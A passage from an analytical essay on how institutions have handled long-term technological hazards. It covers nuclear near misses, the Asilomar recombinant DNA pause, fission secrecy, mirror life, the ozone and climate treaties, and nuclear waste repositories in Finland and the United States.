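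In the 1980s, La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with remarkably few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations, and their examples included air traffic control centres and US Navy aircraft carriers.

On a carrier, aircraft land and take off within metres of fuel, weapons and other aircraft, and much of the crew is very young and soon moves on. The researchers found that even a junior sailor could stop a landing if they saw a danger. In routine periods people followed the chain of command, but in busy periods whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. Crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and got credit for reporting their own mistakes. This directly answers Perrow's point about who should be in charge,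 because the same crew switched between central and local control as conditions required.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both views on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). High reliability seemed likely there because the military had ample money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. No accidental nuclear explosion had ever occurred, but Sagan found many alarming near misses in the records.

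During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as an order to launch, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters headed for the runway, believing that war had begun. An officer drove out flashing his headlights to stop them.

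Another involved a bomber assigned, as a safety measure, to watch the American early-warning radar base at Thule in Greenland in case communications failed. In 1968 the bomber crashed near the base while carrying four hydrogen bombs. If one had detonated, commanders in America could have lost contact with the base and the bomber at the same moment, just as they would in a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that military units often hid mistakes or blamed individuals, which made it harder for others to learn from the mistakes. He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better.

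Defenders of the high-reliability view can reply that people caught these errors in time, as a reliable organisation should. The officer at Volk Field did stop the aircraft, but he wasn't part of any planned safeguard against that wiring fault, so his success is weak evidence that the system would catch the next one. La Porte also objected that his group had never promised freedom from accidents, but had asked how some organisations did so much better than theory predicted. On that reading, the two sides largely agree about the facts. An accident rate low enough to be a great success on aircraft carriers may still be too high when an accident could mean nuclear war.

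### The need for failures that people survive

Organizations also learned high reliability through heavy losses. In 1954 alone, the US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft to accidents. The Navy could study those accidents, redesign its decks and retrain its crews because no single crash threatened the fleet. Fire departments can learn from more than a million American fires a year, and each crash that investigators explain makes millions of later flights safer.

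Rare hazards provide far less evidence. If engineers say that a structure has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing each year, confirming this by observation alone with 95 percent confidence that the true chance is no higher would take almost 30,000 years without a failure (0.9999^n falls to 5 percent when n is about 29,956). Airlines complete that many flights in less than seven hours. Watching many dikes at once helps, but less than it seems to, because one storm can hit them all.

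Engineers can find some hazards before they cause harm by testing components, running simulations and studying near misses, and cryptographers invite others to attack a proposed standard before anyone relies on it. These methods work best when people already understand how the parts behave together. Nielsen describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 that produced 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because a form of lithium that the designers had assumed would be inert took part in the reaction. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, but the designers survived and could correct their calculations for the next test.

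## How scientists have acted on the dangers of their own discoveries

In July 1974, eleven American biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain genetic experiments, although none had yet harmed anyone. Scientists who make a discovery can sometimes see a danger while they are still among the few who could use it, whereas engineers mostly learn about hazards later, from failures.

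### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different sources. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 two other Californian laboratories had shown that bacteria would copy recombinant DNA, and many more groups could soon do the same.

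The biologists could decide a good deal for themselves because few laboratories had the technique, government grants paid for most of the work, and no company was selling a product made with it. Berg's group asked for a pause on the experiments that worried them most, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Sundaram (2023) points out in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that they had no evidence either way on whether the experiments were dangerous. As far as anyone can tell, everyone kept to the pause.

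Scientists' voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed that most work could resume if precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded.

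The rules came under pressure almost immediately. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened in 1976, and several groups were racing to copy the gene for insulin. In 1977 one group, at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

NIH began to relax the rules in January 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only minimal precautions. This was partly because the evidence had improved. Specialists in infectious disease had judged in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium could not turn into an epidemic germ. In a later test, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. But biologists had also lobbied hard against stricter federal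 laws, and Congress passed none. Since the evidence and the biologists' self-interest both favoured relaxing the rules, it is hard to say how much each contributed. The decision has held up well, since the ordinary laboratory strains have caused no known epidemic.

### Who was missing from Asilomar

According to Sundaram, the meeting included, besides the biologists, a handful of lawyers, one bioethicist and a few journalists who were effectively under embargo. This raises the suspicion that the scientists acted visibly to avoid harsher rules from outside.

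The public became involved later. On the evening that NIH announced its rules, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should be allowed to do recombinant DNA research in the city. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. It asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements, and the city adopted an ordinance in February 1977. Issues in Science and Technology credits this process with building the trust that let Cambridge become a centre of the biotechnology industry. Other factors helped, including the presence of two of the world's leading universities, but public scrutiny did not stop the research.

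The meeting also left biological warfare and gene therapy off its agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that the organisers had defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". Narrowing the agenda probably made it easier to agree within a few days, but the agreement then covered only accidents in open laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union had joined it, yet was already building a secret programme that used the new genetic methods to try to make diseases harder to treat. The treaty did not stop that programme, and a discussion at Asilomar would hardly have done so.

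In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. This time the organisers invited many more people from outside biology and put weapons and AI on the agenda. Participants wrote short appeals, called entreaties, which others could sign, rather than trying to agree on a single set of rules. In one, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers said that nobody should create "mirror life", a hypothetical kind of organism, unless research convincingly shows that it would pose no severe risk. Some of the signatories add in Think Global Health that scientific self-restraint is not enough and that governments need to turn the concern into lasting policy.

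### Nuclear fission

The physicist Leo Szilard saw the danger of nuclear energy before anyone had discovered fission. In 1933 he realised that if a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom. The number of splits would then double at every step, reaching about 1.2 × 10^24 after 80 doublings, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, all 80 steps take less than a millionth of a second. Szilard patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

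After chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, Szilard asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on the subject. Each group controlled only its own papers. Enrico Fermi, working with Szilard in New York, reluctantly agreed to wait. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in March and April 1939 it reported that fission released extra neutrons. The Americans then published too. Issues in Science and Technology attributes the refusal to a desire for credit, though the French physicists also believed in open publication and doubted that everyone else would keep quiet. By the end of April, Germany was banning uranium exports and its officials had met secretly to discuss military uses.

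Szilard's next plan did more to protect careers by letting physicists submit papers to journals as usual, which would record who had discovered what and when, while editors held back the sensitive ones. American journals adopted a version of this in 1940, during the war in Europe. Fermi's measurements of how graphite behaves in a reactor remained unpublished. German physicists got the same measurement wrong and chose heavy water, which was much scarcer, although historians disagree about how far this set them back.

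Trying to keep a secret that many people already partly know can also draw attention to it. Soviet physicists noticed that papers on fission had become rare in the main American journal, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act.

Szilard wanted to slow Germany's nuclear research while his own side went faster, and he never tried to stop the research itself. In August 1939 he helped draft the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. From June 1942 the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, replaced scientists' voluntary secrecy with background checks, remote sites and strict limits on what each person could know, but Soviet spies still got in.

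### Influence after the bomb

Once the American government had committed to building a bomb, scientists could refuse to take part but could not stop the project. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after it became clear that Germany was not close to a weapon, and the work went on without him. In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited place before using it on a city. The next month about 70 scientists signed a petition that Szilard had written, but officials never passed it to President Truman. But a panel of four leading physicists, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Because the scientists disagreed, officials could choose which advice to follow.

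Scientists had more success in Congress after the war. Their lobbying helped defeat a bill that would have given the armed forces a larger role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that put it under a civilian commission. But the law also made whole categories of nuclear knowledge secret by default. The FBI and a congressional committee then pursued members of the scientists' new federation and smeared several as communist sympathisers.

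Physicists also helped design the most ambitious attempt at international control. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which Oppenheimer did much to shape, proposed an international authority that would run uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants everywhere. Inspectors alone could not easily tell a peaceful plant from a military one, but if no state was allowed to run such a plant, finding one under a state's control would itself be a warning.

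Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June. It added punishments for violators that no great power could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy the weapons and then agree on controls. At the end of December a UN commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

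Better drafting would probably not have saved the negotiations. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its main military advantage in return for a promise. Scientists could describe a workable system of control but had no way to make either government trust the other enough to make the first concession.

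After that, scientists still had influence, but as advisers rather than decision-makers. In 1949 Oppenheimer's advisory committee opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but three months later Truman ordered work to go ahead. Advice was more effective when a government had its own reasons to listen. Research on radioactive fallout helped to turn the public against testing nuclear weapons in the open air, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, which could by then test underground, agreed to stop it.

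### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth almost always uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would be built entirely from the opposite forms. None exists, but Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create one in 10 to 30 years.

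In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems and natural predators evolved to recognise ordinary bacteria and might miss mirror ones, which could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) adds that treatments for people would be limited and that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

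Some of the scientists who warned about mirror cells had wanted to make them, so they could act on the danger directly by stopping. The biologist Kate Adamala said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

Scientists raised the danger of mirror cells in *Science* as early as 1992, as Ireland (2026) recounts in *Danger in the mirror*. Research bodies in China and Europe later funded related work, and in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project that aimed to build mirror cells. The 1992 warning was short, and nobody studied the risk thoroughly until mirror cells seemed closer to being possible. The 2024 warning came with a long technical report that funders could check.

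Funders and official bodies have since responded in different ways:

- Several American funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, while Britain's main research funder has added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.
- UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in its brief *Mirror Life*, calls for international guardrails well before anyone can create such an organism.
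- The British government has promised to work on identifying and reducing the risks. An American and a Chinese arms control organisation have jointly called for national and international safeguards, according to the newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026*.

Most of these actions are statements or funding decisions, and none is a binding international ban. An international group described in Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is preparing recommendations for governments. Its co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In November 2026, Glickstein still described the policy discussion as emerging. That month, British researchers proposed detecting mirror organisms with twisted light, but had not yet run any tests, according to Nield (2026) in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could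 End Humanity*.

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, disputes the warning about mirror life. In BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, he says there is only weak evidence that mirror organisms would evade the immune system. In some animal studies, short mirror-image molecules provoked strong immune responses. Perrin also expects several existing antibiotics to work against mirror organisms and thinks naturally occurring drug-resistant germs are the greater threat. Experiments on mirror molecules could settle part of this dispute without anyone making a mirror organism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, is offering grants for these experiments.

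Even if Perrin is right, the case for building mirror bacteria remains weak, because they would have few uses. The WHO document suggests that chemists could make enough of the useful mirror molecules without them. These molecules might become longer-lasting medicines, so the more serious dispute is about how much of this research to restrict. MIT Technology Review's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China who works on mirror molecules, considers a broad moratorium on early research premature. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write the 2024 warning and co-founded a company that studies mirror proteins, agrees that the molecules are useful but wants the limit set well short of a living cell. If only the last step were forbidden, a single small violation would put everyone at risk.

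The essay *Mirror Life* argues against restrictions on the grounds that earlier calls for moratoria were followed by benefits and not by the disasters people feared. That is fair for most recombinant DNA experiments, but it is weak evidence about mirror life. Tests gradually showed that the ordinary laboratory bacteria used in recombinant DNA work were harmless, and nobody could safely test a mirror bacterium in the same way.

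### Conditions for restraint

The three episodes suggest four conditions under which scientists can hold back:

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Nuclear fission, 1939 | Mirror life, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The community is small | Yes | Yes, but spread across rival countries | Yes |
| Private stakes are low | Mostly, until companies formed | No, physicists were competing for credit | Yes for organisms, less so for molecules |
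| A pause costs little | Yes | Only a pause in publishing | Yes |
| Someone sees the danger before the benefits arrive | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Scientists saw the danger early in all three cases, so early recognition can't explain why the results differed. It also didn't guarantee restraint over mirror life, where the American grant came 27 years after the first warning.

Having few laboratories matters most when a single defector can ruin an agreement to pause research. If each laboratory independently has a 99 percent chance of keeping to a pause, ten laboratories will all keep to it about 90 percent of the time, but 300 will do so only about 5 percent of the time. In 1939 one refusal in Paris ended Leo Szilard's first attempt to keep fission research secret. More recently, the organisers of a 2015 international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited babies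 until questions of safety and public consent were settled. But thousands of laboratories had the tools, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had made gene-edited babies.

Scientists' private stakes can change, sometimes by design. Physicists became more willing to withhold papers when journals offered to protect their claims to a discovery. Biologists' stakes rose once insulin was valuable enough to compete over, but by then NIH had rules in place and could withdraw grants from people who broke them. The 1974 moratorium therefore had to last only until those rules were written, not through the arrival of an industry.

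Fission differed from the other two mainly because pausing seemed more dangerous. Physicists who had fled Hitler feared that if they stopped, Germany would get the bomb first, and after 1945 the American and Soviet governments had similar fears about each other. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this with mirror bacteria, which seem to offer no comparable advantage and could harm the country that made them. This is a good reason for hope, but governments don't always reject weapons on those grounds. The Soviet Union spent years working on germs that could have infected its own people, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, include a state seeking a new biological weapon in their scenarios for mirror life.

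The conditions were drawn from these episodes, so the episodes can't fully confirm them. Mirror life is the closest thing to a new test, and restraint has lasted two years, which is consistent with the conditions. The test has been easy so far because nobody has had to give up an organism they could build. The UN advisers expect continued progress to lower the cost and widen the range of people who might try to build one. Ireland quotes Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, who often hears that it is too early for rules. She asks which signs would show that it is no longer too early, and who is responsible for watching for them.

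## Whether better results come from the institutions or from easier problems

Technical institutions may have a good record partly because governments give them problems that experts can measure, contain and fix at a tolerable price, and leave the rest to politicians. If so, the third premise would be true as a description, but we could infer little from it about how these institutions would handle harder problems.

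A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose technical and political bodies both solve 80 percent of easy problems and 20 percent of hard ones. If 90 percent of the problems that reach technical bodies are easy, those bodies will succeed 74 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If only 30 percent of the problems that reach political bodies are easy, those bodies will succeed 38 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). The technical bodies' success rate would be nearly twice as high only because they received easier problems.

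Two comparisons help to test whether better results come from the institutions or from easier problems. Similar scientific institutions studied ozone loss and climate change, which are very different problems. Finland and the United States both tried to bury nuclear waste, with similar engineering but different politics.

### Ozone

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then goes through a cycle:

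Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays within several years, before anyone had observed any ozone loss, but other uses kept growing. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) points out that this was far worse than forecast. Forecasters had left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles that form in the extremely cold air over the pole.

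In September 1987, 24 governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before researchers had firmly established that chlorine caused the ozone hole. Governments later strengthened the treaty, so that rich countries stopped making CFCs for most uses by 1996 and helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every country has now ratified it. The first agreement came 13 years after the warning about CFCs, whereas the American rule on leaded petrol took about 51 years.

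The results have been very good. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. In a simulation that NASA scientists published in 2009, uncontrolled growth in these chemicals destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

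The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of this recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes its size to unusual weather. A NASA scientist estimated that it would have been roughly 10 to 20 percent larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

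### Climate change

WMO and UNEP, the UN bodies that sponsor the ozone assessments, also set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. In 1979, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences had already estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC's 2021 estimate of 2.5 to 4°C falls inside that range, so scientists knew the approximate size of the climate problem six years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

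Governments have since signed major climate agreements in 1992, 1997 and 2015, but emissions have kept rising. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, estimated that fossil fuels and cement would release a record 38.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about two-thirds more than in 1990. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming of about 2.8°C this century under existing policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments kept all their pledges. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments had promised to hold warming well below 2°C.

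The science was similar, but the problems differed in ways that made ozone loss much easier to stop:

| | Ozone loss | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few dozen chemical companies made most CFCs | Thousands of companies extract fossil fuels, and billions of people burn them |
| Substitutes | Available for most uses within about ten years of the treaty | Cheap for electricity only since the 2010s, and still costly for steel, cement and long flights |
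| Cost | Small compared with the benefits, even for a country acting alone | Replacing much of the world's energy system |
| Time before visible harm | 11 years from the warning to the discovery of the hole | Decades, with early damage hard to tell from ordinary bad weather |

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the costs and benefits to the United States explain much of the difference. American officials estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Cutting CFCs would have been worth about $1.4 trillion to Americans even if no other country had joined. One prominent estimate for the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate put the American costs at $325 billion and the benefits at $12 billion. Kyoto's estimated benefits depend heavily on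 the discount rate and the expected damage from warming, and many would now put them much higher. But no plausible revision makes stopping climate change as worthwhile for one country as stopping CFCs was.

The number of CFC producers probably mattered less than what they could sell instead. CFCs brought in only a few percent of revenue at DuPont, the largest maker. DuPont could also sell substitutes to the same customers, which a coal company cannot do.

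Luck also helped. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have based these products on bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought the world would then have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to understand it.

### How institutions made the ozone problem easier

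Institutions helped to lower the cost of replacing CFCs, which Sunstein's explanation treats as a fixed part of the problem. DuPont largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when American interest in regulation faded, and started again in 1986, when new controls looked likely. After the treaty, electronics companies that had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs found that they could use water or skip the cleaning.

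Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit to panels of experts, many from industry, who told governments which uses of CFCs companies could already replace. Governments then tightened the limits, which gave companies a reason to develop more substitutes. The IPCC has never worked so closely with the engineers who would have to make the changes, so the scientific institutions for ozone and climate were similar but not identical.

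Monitoring also made a difference after the treaty, by revealing a violation that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had unexpectedly risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell quickly. In simulations reported in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, emissions continuing at 67,000 tonnes a year would have delayed the hole's recovery by well over a decade.

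But the ozone institutions have done less well with the parts of the problem that were harder or that they didn't watch. Rich countries were supposed to stop most uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, but American strawberry growers had no equally good replacement and got exemptions for about another decade. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape and that production would fall. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts typical losses at 3.6 percent. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), factories' use of these chemicals grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. Reimann and colleagues estimate that without further measures, the emissions could delay the ozone layer's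 recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

In November 2026, governments agreed to provide $695 million over the next three years to help poorer countries follow the treaty, but they did not agree on how to run new monitoring stations. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the WMO's warning that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery.

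The climate record has improved as the problem has become easier. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s, partly because governments had subsidised them, and UNEP now projects less warming than it did when governments signed the Paris Agreement. Institutions and problems therefore affect each other. The comparison still counts against the simplest version of the third premise, because decades of excellent climate science did not bring warming under control while the remedy was expensive.

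### Finland's repository

Comparing how countries dispose of spent nuclear fuel holds the problem more nearly constant. In 1957 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended burying nuclear waste deep underground, and most countries with nuclear power have since chosen some version of this. Finland's method is to seal the fuel in iron-and-copper canisters, surround them with clay and leave them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres down in old, hard rock.

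In 1983 the Finnish government planned to choose a nuclear waste site by 2000 and start disposal around 2020. Geologists screened the whole country, then drilled at a handful of places. A 1987 law gave the host municipality an absolute veto. Posiva, a company owned by the country's two nuclear power producers, eventually proposed Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki that already had two reactors.

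Eurajoki at first opposed a repository but dropped its opposition in the 1990s. It already depended on the power plant for jobs and tax revenue, and Posiva helped finance a new home for the elderly. In January 2000 the council voted 20 to 7 in favour, and parliament approved the project the next year by 159 to 3. The council's consent was real, since it could have refused, but consent was easier to get from people who already lived beside reactors and benefited from them.

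Digging at the site, called Onkalo, began in 2004. Posiva applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021. The regulator had expected to finish its review in about two years but took more than four. According to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026), the regulator and its outside experts had by then spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000.

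The government granted the licence on 22 October 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), Posiva may dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, but it can't start until the regulator has made a final inspection, and it has not given a start date. It expects to keep filling tunnels until the 2120s, when responsibility will pass to the state. Finland has succeeded in choosing, building and licensing a repository, but has not yet buried any spent fuel there. It will take far longer to learn whether the canisters last, and Finland's institutions will have to keep their commitment to the repository in the meantime.

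### Yucca Mountain

The American plan was sensible as written. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department of Energy to compare several sites and start taking waste from power companies by 1998, with a levy on nuclear electricity to fund the work. A state could veto a site, but Congress could override the veto. Most people expected one repository in the West and another in the East, so no region would bear the whole burden.

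This arrangement lasted less than five years. In 1986 the department suspended its search in the East, where many states had objected. By then it had chosen three western sites for detailed study, in Texas, Washington and Nevada. In 1987, before geologists had done the detailed studies at any of the three sites, Congress ended the comparison and ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Texas and Washington had powerful leaders in the House of Representatives, while Nevada had little influence and no nuclear power plants. Nevada vetoed the site in 2002, and Congress overrode the veto.

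The safety standard also changed during the project. The EPA originally required protection for 10,000 years. In 2004 a federal court rejected that cutoff because Congress had told the agency to follow the National Academy's advice. The academy had recommended covering the period of greatest risk, which could come much later. In 2008 the EPA kept a limit of 0.15 millisieverts a year for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 1 millisievert a year from then until one million years. The higher limit is about a third of the natural radiation an average American receives each year.

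The argument for the longer period is reasonable. A canister might last 10,000 years and then leak, so a standard that stopped there could approve a repository that only postponed the harm. But geologists may be unable to make the numerical predictions that the longer period requires. Macfarlane (2011), in *It's 2050*, writes that some countries accept that little can be said accurately beyond a few thousand years and rely on several lines of evidence instead. Finland, for instance, limits people's radiation doses for several thousand years and after that mainly limits how much radioactive material may escape. Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, reports that a commission appointed by President Obama, which included Macfarlane, also considered a million-year requirement unrealistic.

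The new standard made Yucca Mountain harder to defend in public, but it didn't stop the project. The Obama administration stopped it in 2010, after the government had spent more than $15 billion. Officials cited a political stalemate, while Cambridge Blog calls the decision a political payoff to Harry Reid of Nevada, the Senate majority leader. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept reviewing the application and concluded in 2014 that the design would meet the safety requirements for the period after closure, including the million-year limit. They did not recommend allowing construction, partly because the government lacked the necessary rights to land and water.

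The United States has about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel and no permanent place to put it, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026). The government has also paid power companies more than $10 billion in damages because it didn't start collecting their waste in 1998.

### Consent or size

Finland may have succeeded because it asked permission. Sweden is one of two other cases Macfarlane describes that support this explanation. Its waste company first chose eight sites on technical grounds and met protests, then asked for volunteers and found none that were suitable. It finally approached communities that already had nuclear facilities, and two of them competed for the repository. The same company got a different result after changing how it chose a site. The losing community received 75 percent of the compensation because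 the winner would get the long-term jobs.

The United States also succeeded in opening a deep repository for waste from nuclear weapons work, near Carlsbad, New Mexico, in the late 1990s. The town supported the project, and the state has some power to regulate it. Deep disposal was evidently politically possible in at least one part of the country. The engineering was imperfect, and in 2014 a badly packed drum burst and closed the site for almost three years.

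But Finland also had an easier task. The United States already has nearly 15 times as much spent fuel as Onkalo is allowed to hold. Finland had no conflict between states and a national government to overcome. Its waste company belonged to the power producers, whereas the US program was run by the Department of Energy, which had a history of secrecy at its weapons sites. The engineering differed too, because Yucca Mountain is volcanic rock above the water table and needed another kind of canister. The comparison shows that technical competence is not enough without lasting political consent, but it can't separate the effect of consent from these other differences.

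### What the comparisons leave out

Neither comparison tests the third premise directly, because that would require two places with similar problems and politics, one with strong technical institutions and the other with weak ones. Historians also choose these cases already knowing how they turned out, and the two cases in each comparison differ in so many ways that several explanations can fit equally well.

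Comparing earthquakes comes closer to showing whether better results come from institutions or from easier problems. In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti and killed at least tens of thousands of people, with some estimates above 300,000. The next month, an earthquake that released about 500 times as much energy killed about 525 people in Chile. Chile had long enforced strict building codes, while Haiti had no effective national code. Haiti was also much poorer, and its earthquake was shallower and closer to a crowded capital, so codes don't explain the whole difference. But engineers can see why particular buildings stood or fell, which makes it very likely that Chile's codes saved many lives.

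Air travel gives weaker evidence of the same kind. Airlines in Africa fly many of the same aircraft as airlines elsewhere but have a higher accident rate, and African states complete far fewer of their accident reports. Money and airport equipment matter too. Still, such large differences between places that face similar hazards are hard to explain by the ease of the problem alone.

### The hazards that engineers created

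Even a real benefit from technical institutions may be smaller than it looks, because engineers and scientists created many of the hazards they later helped to control. Thomas Midgley, whose team introduced leaded petrol, also led the work that produced CFCs as refrigerants in 1928. He was trying to make refrigerators safer, since the gases then in use were poisonous or flammable. The main long-term replacements for CFCs don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the Montreal Protocol in 2016 to reduce those as well.

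Nuclear waste has a similar history. Macfarlane notes that nuclear engineers got more rewards for designing reactors than for disposing of waste, and the industry made its money from electricity. Companies and governments therefore built reactors for decades without a permanent place to put the spent fuel.

One reply is that the people who fixed the harm were not the ones who caused it. Molina and Rowland worked at a university and had no part in selling CFCs. But the credit in the third premise goes to science and engineering institutions in general, which include industrial laboratories. If we count only the scientists who gave warnings and the regulators who listened, we judge the system only by its successful part.

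A fair account would also include the technologies' benefits, such as refrigerated food and medicine and low-carbon electricity, and natural hazards such as smallpox and earthquakes. No one has produced a convincing total. Nuclear weapons are the hardest to include, because any estimate of their harm depends on the chance of a war that hasn't happened. The evidence therefore shows that technical institutions have often reduced particular dangers once people recognised them, but not that they have reduced the total danger to humanity.

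The third premise therefore needs to be narrower. Technical institutions have improved control over long-term hazards when people could detect the harm in time, when an affordable remedy existed or regulation could help produce one, and when governments and the people affected were willing to keep using it. Biologists had most of these advantages at Asilomar, where precautions were fairly cheap and governments could enforce them through research grants.

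## How a disruptive technology can outrun the institutions that manage it

According to the fourth premise, disruptive technologies may take away the advantages that technical institutions had with earlier hazards. A technology could improve too quickly, have effects that nobody notices or predicts in time, spread to too many users, or set off a race in which nobody dares to be careful.

### Growth during the response lag

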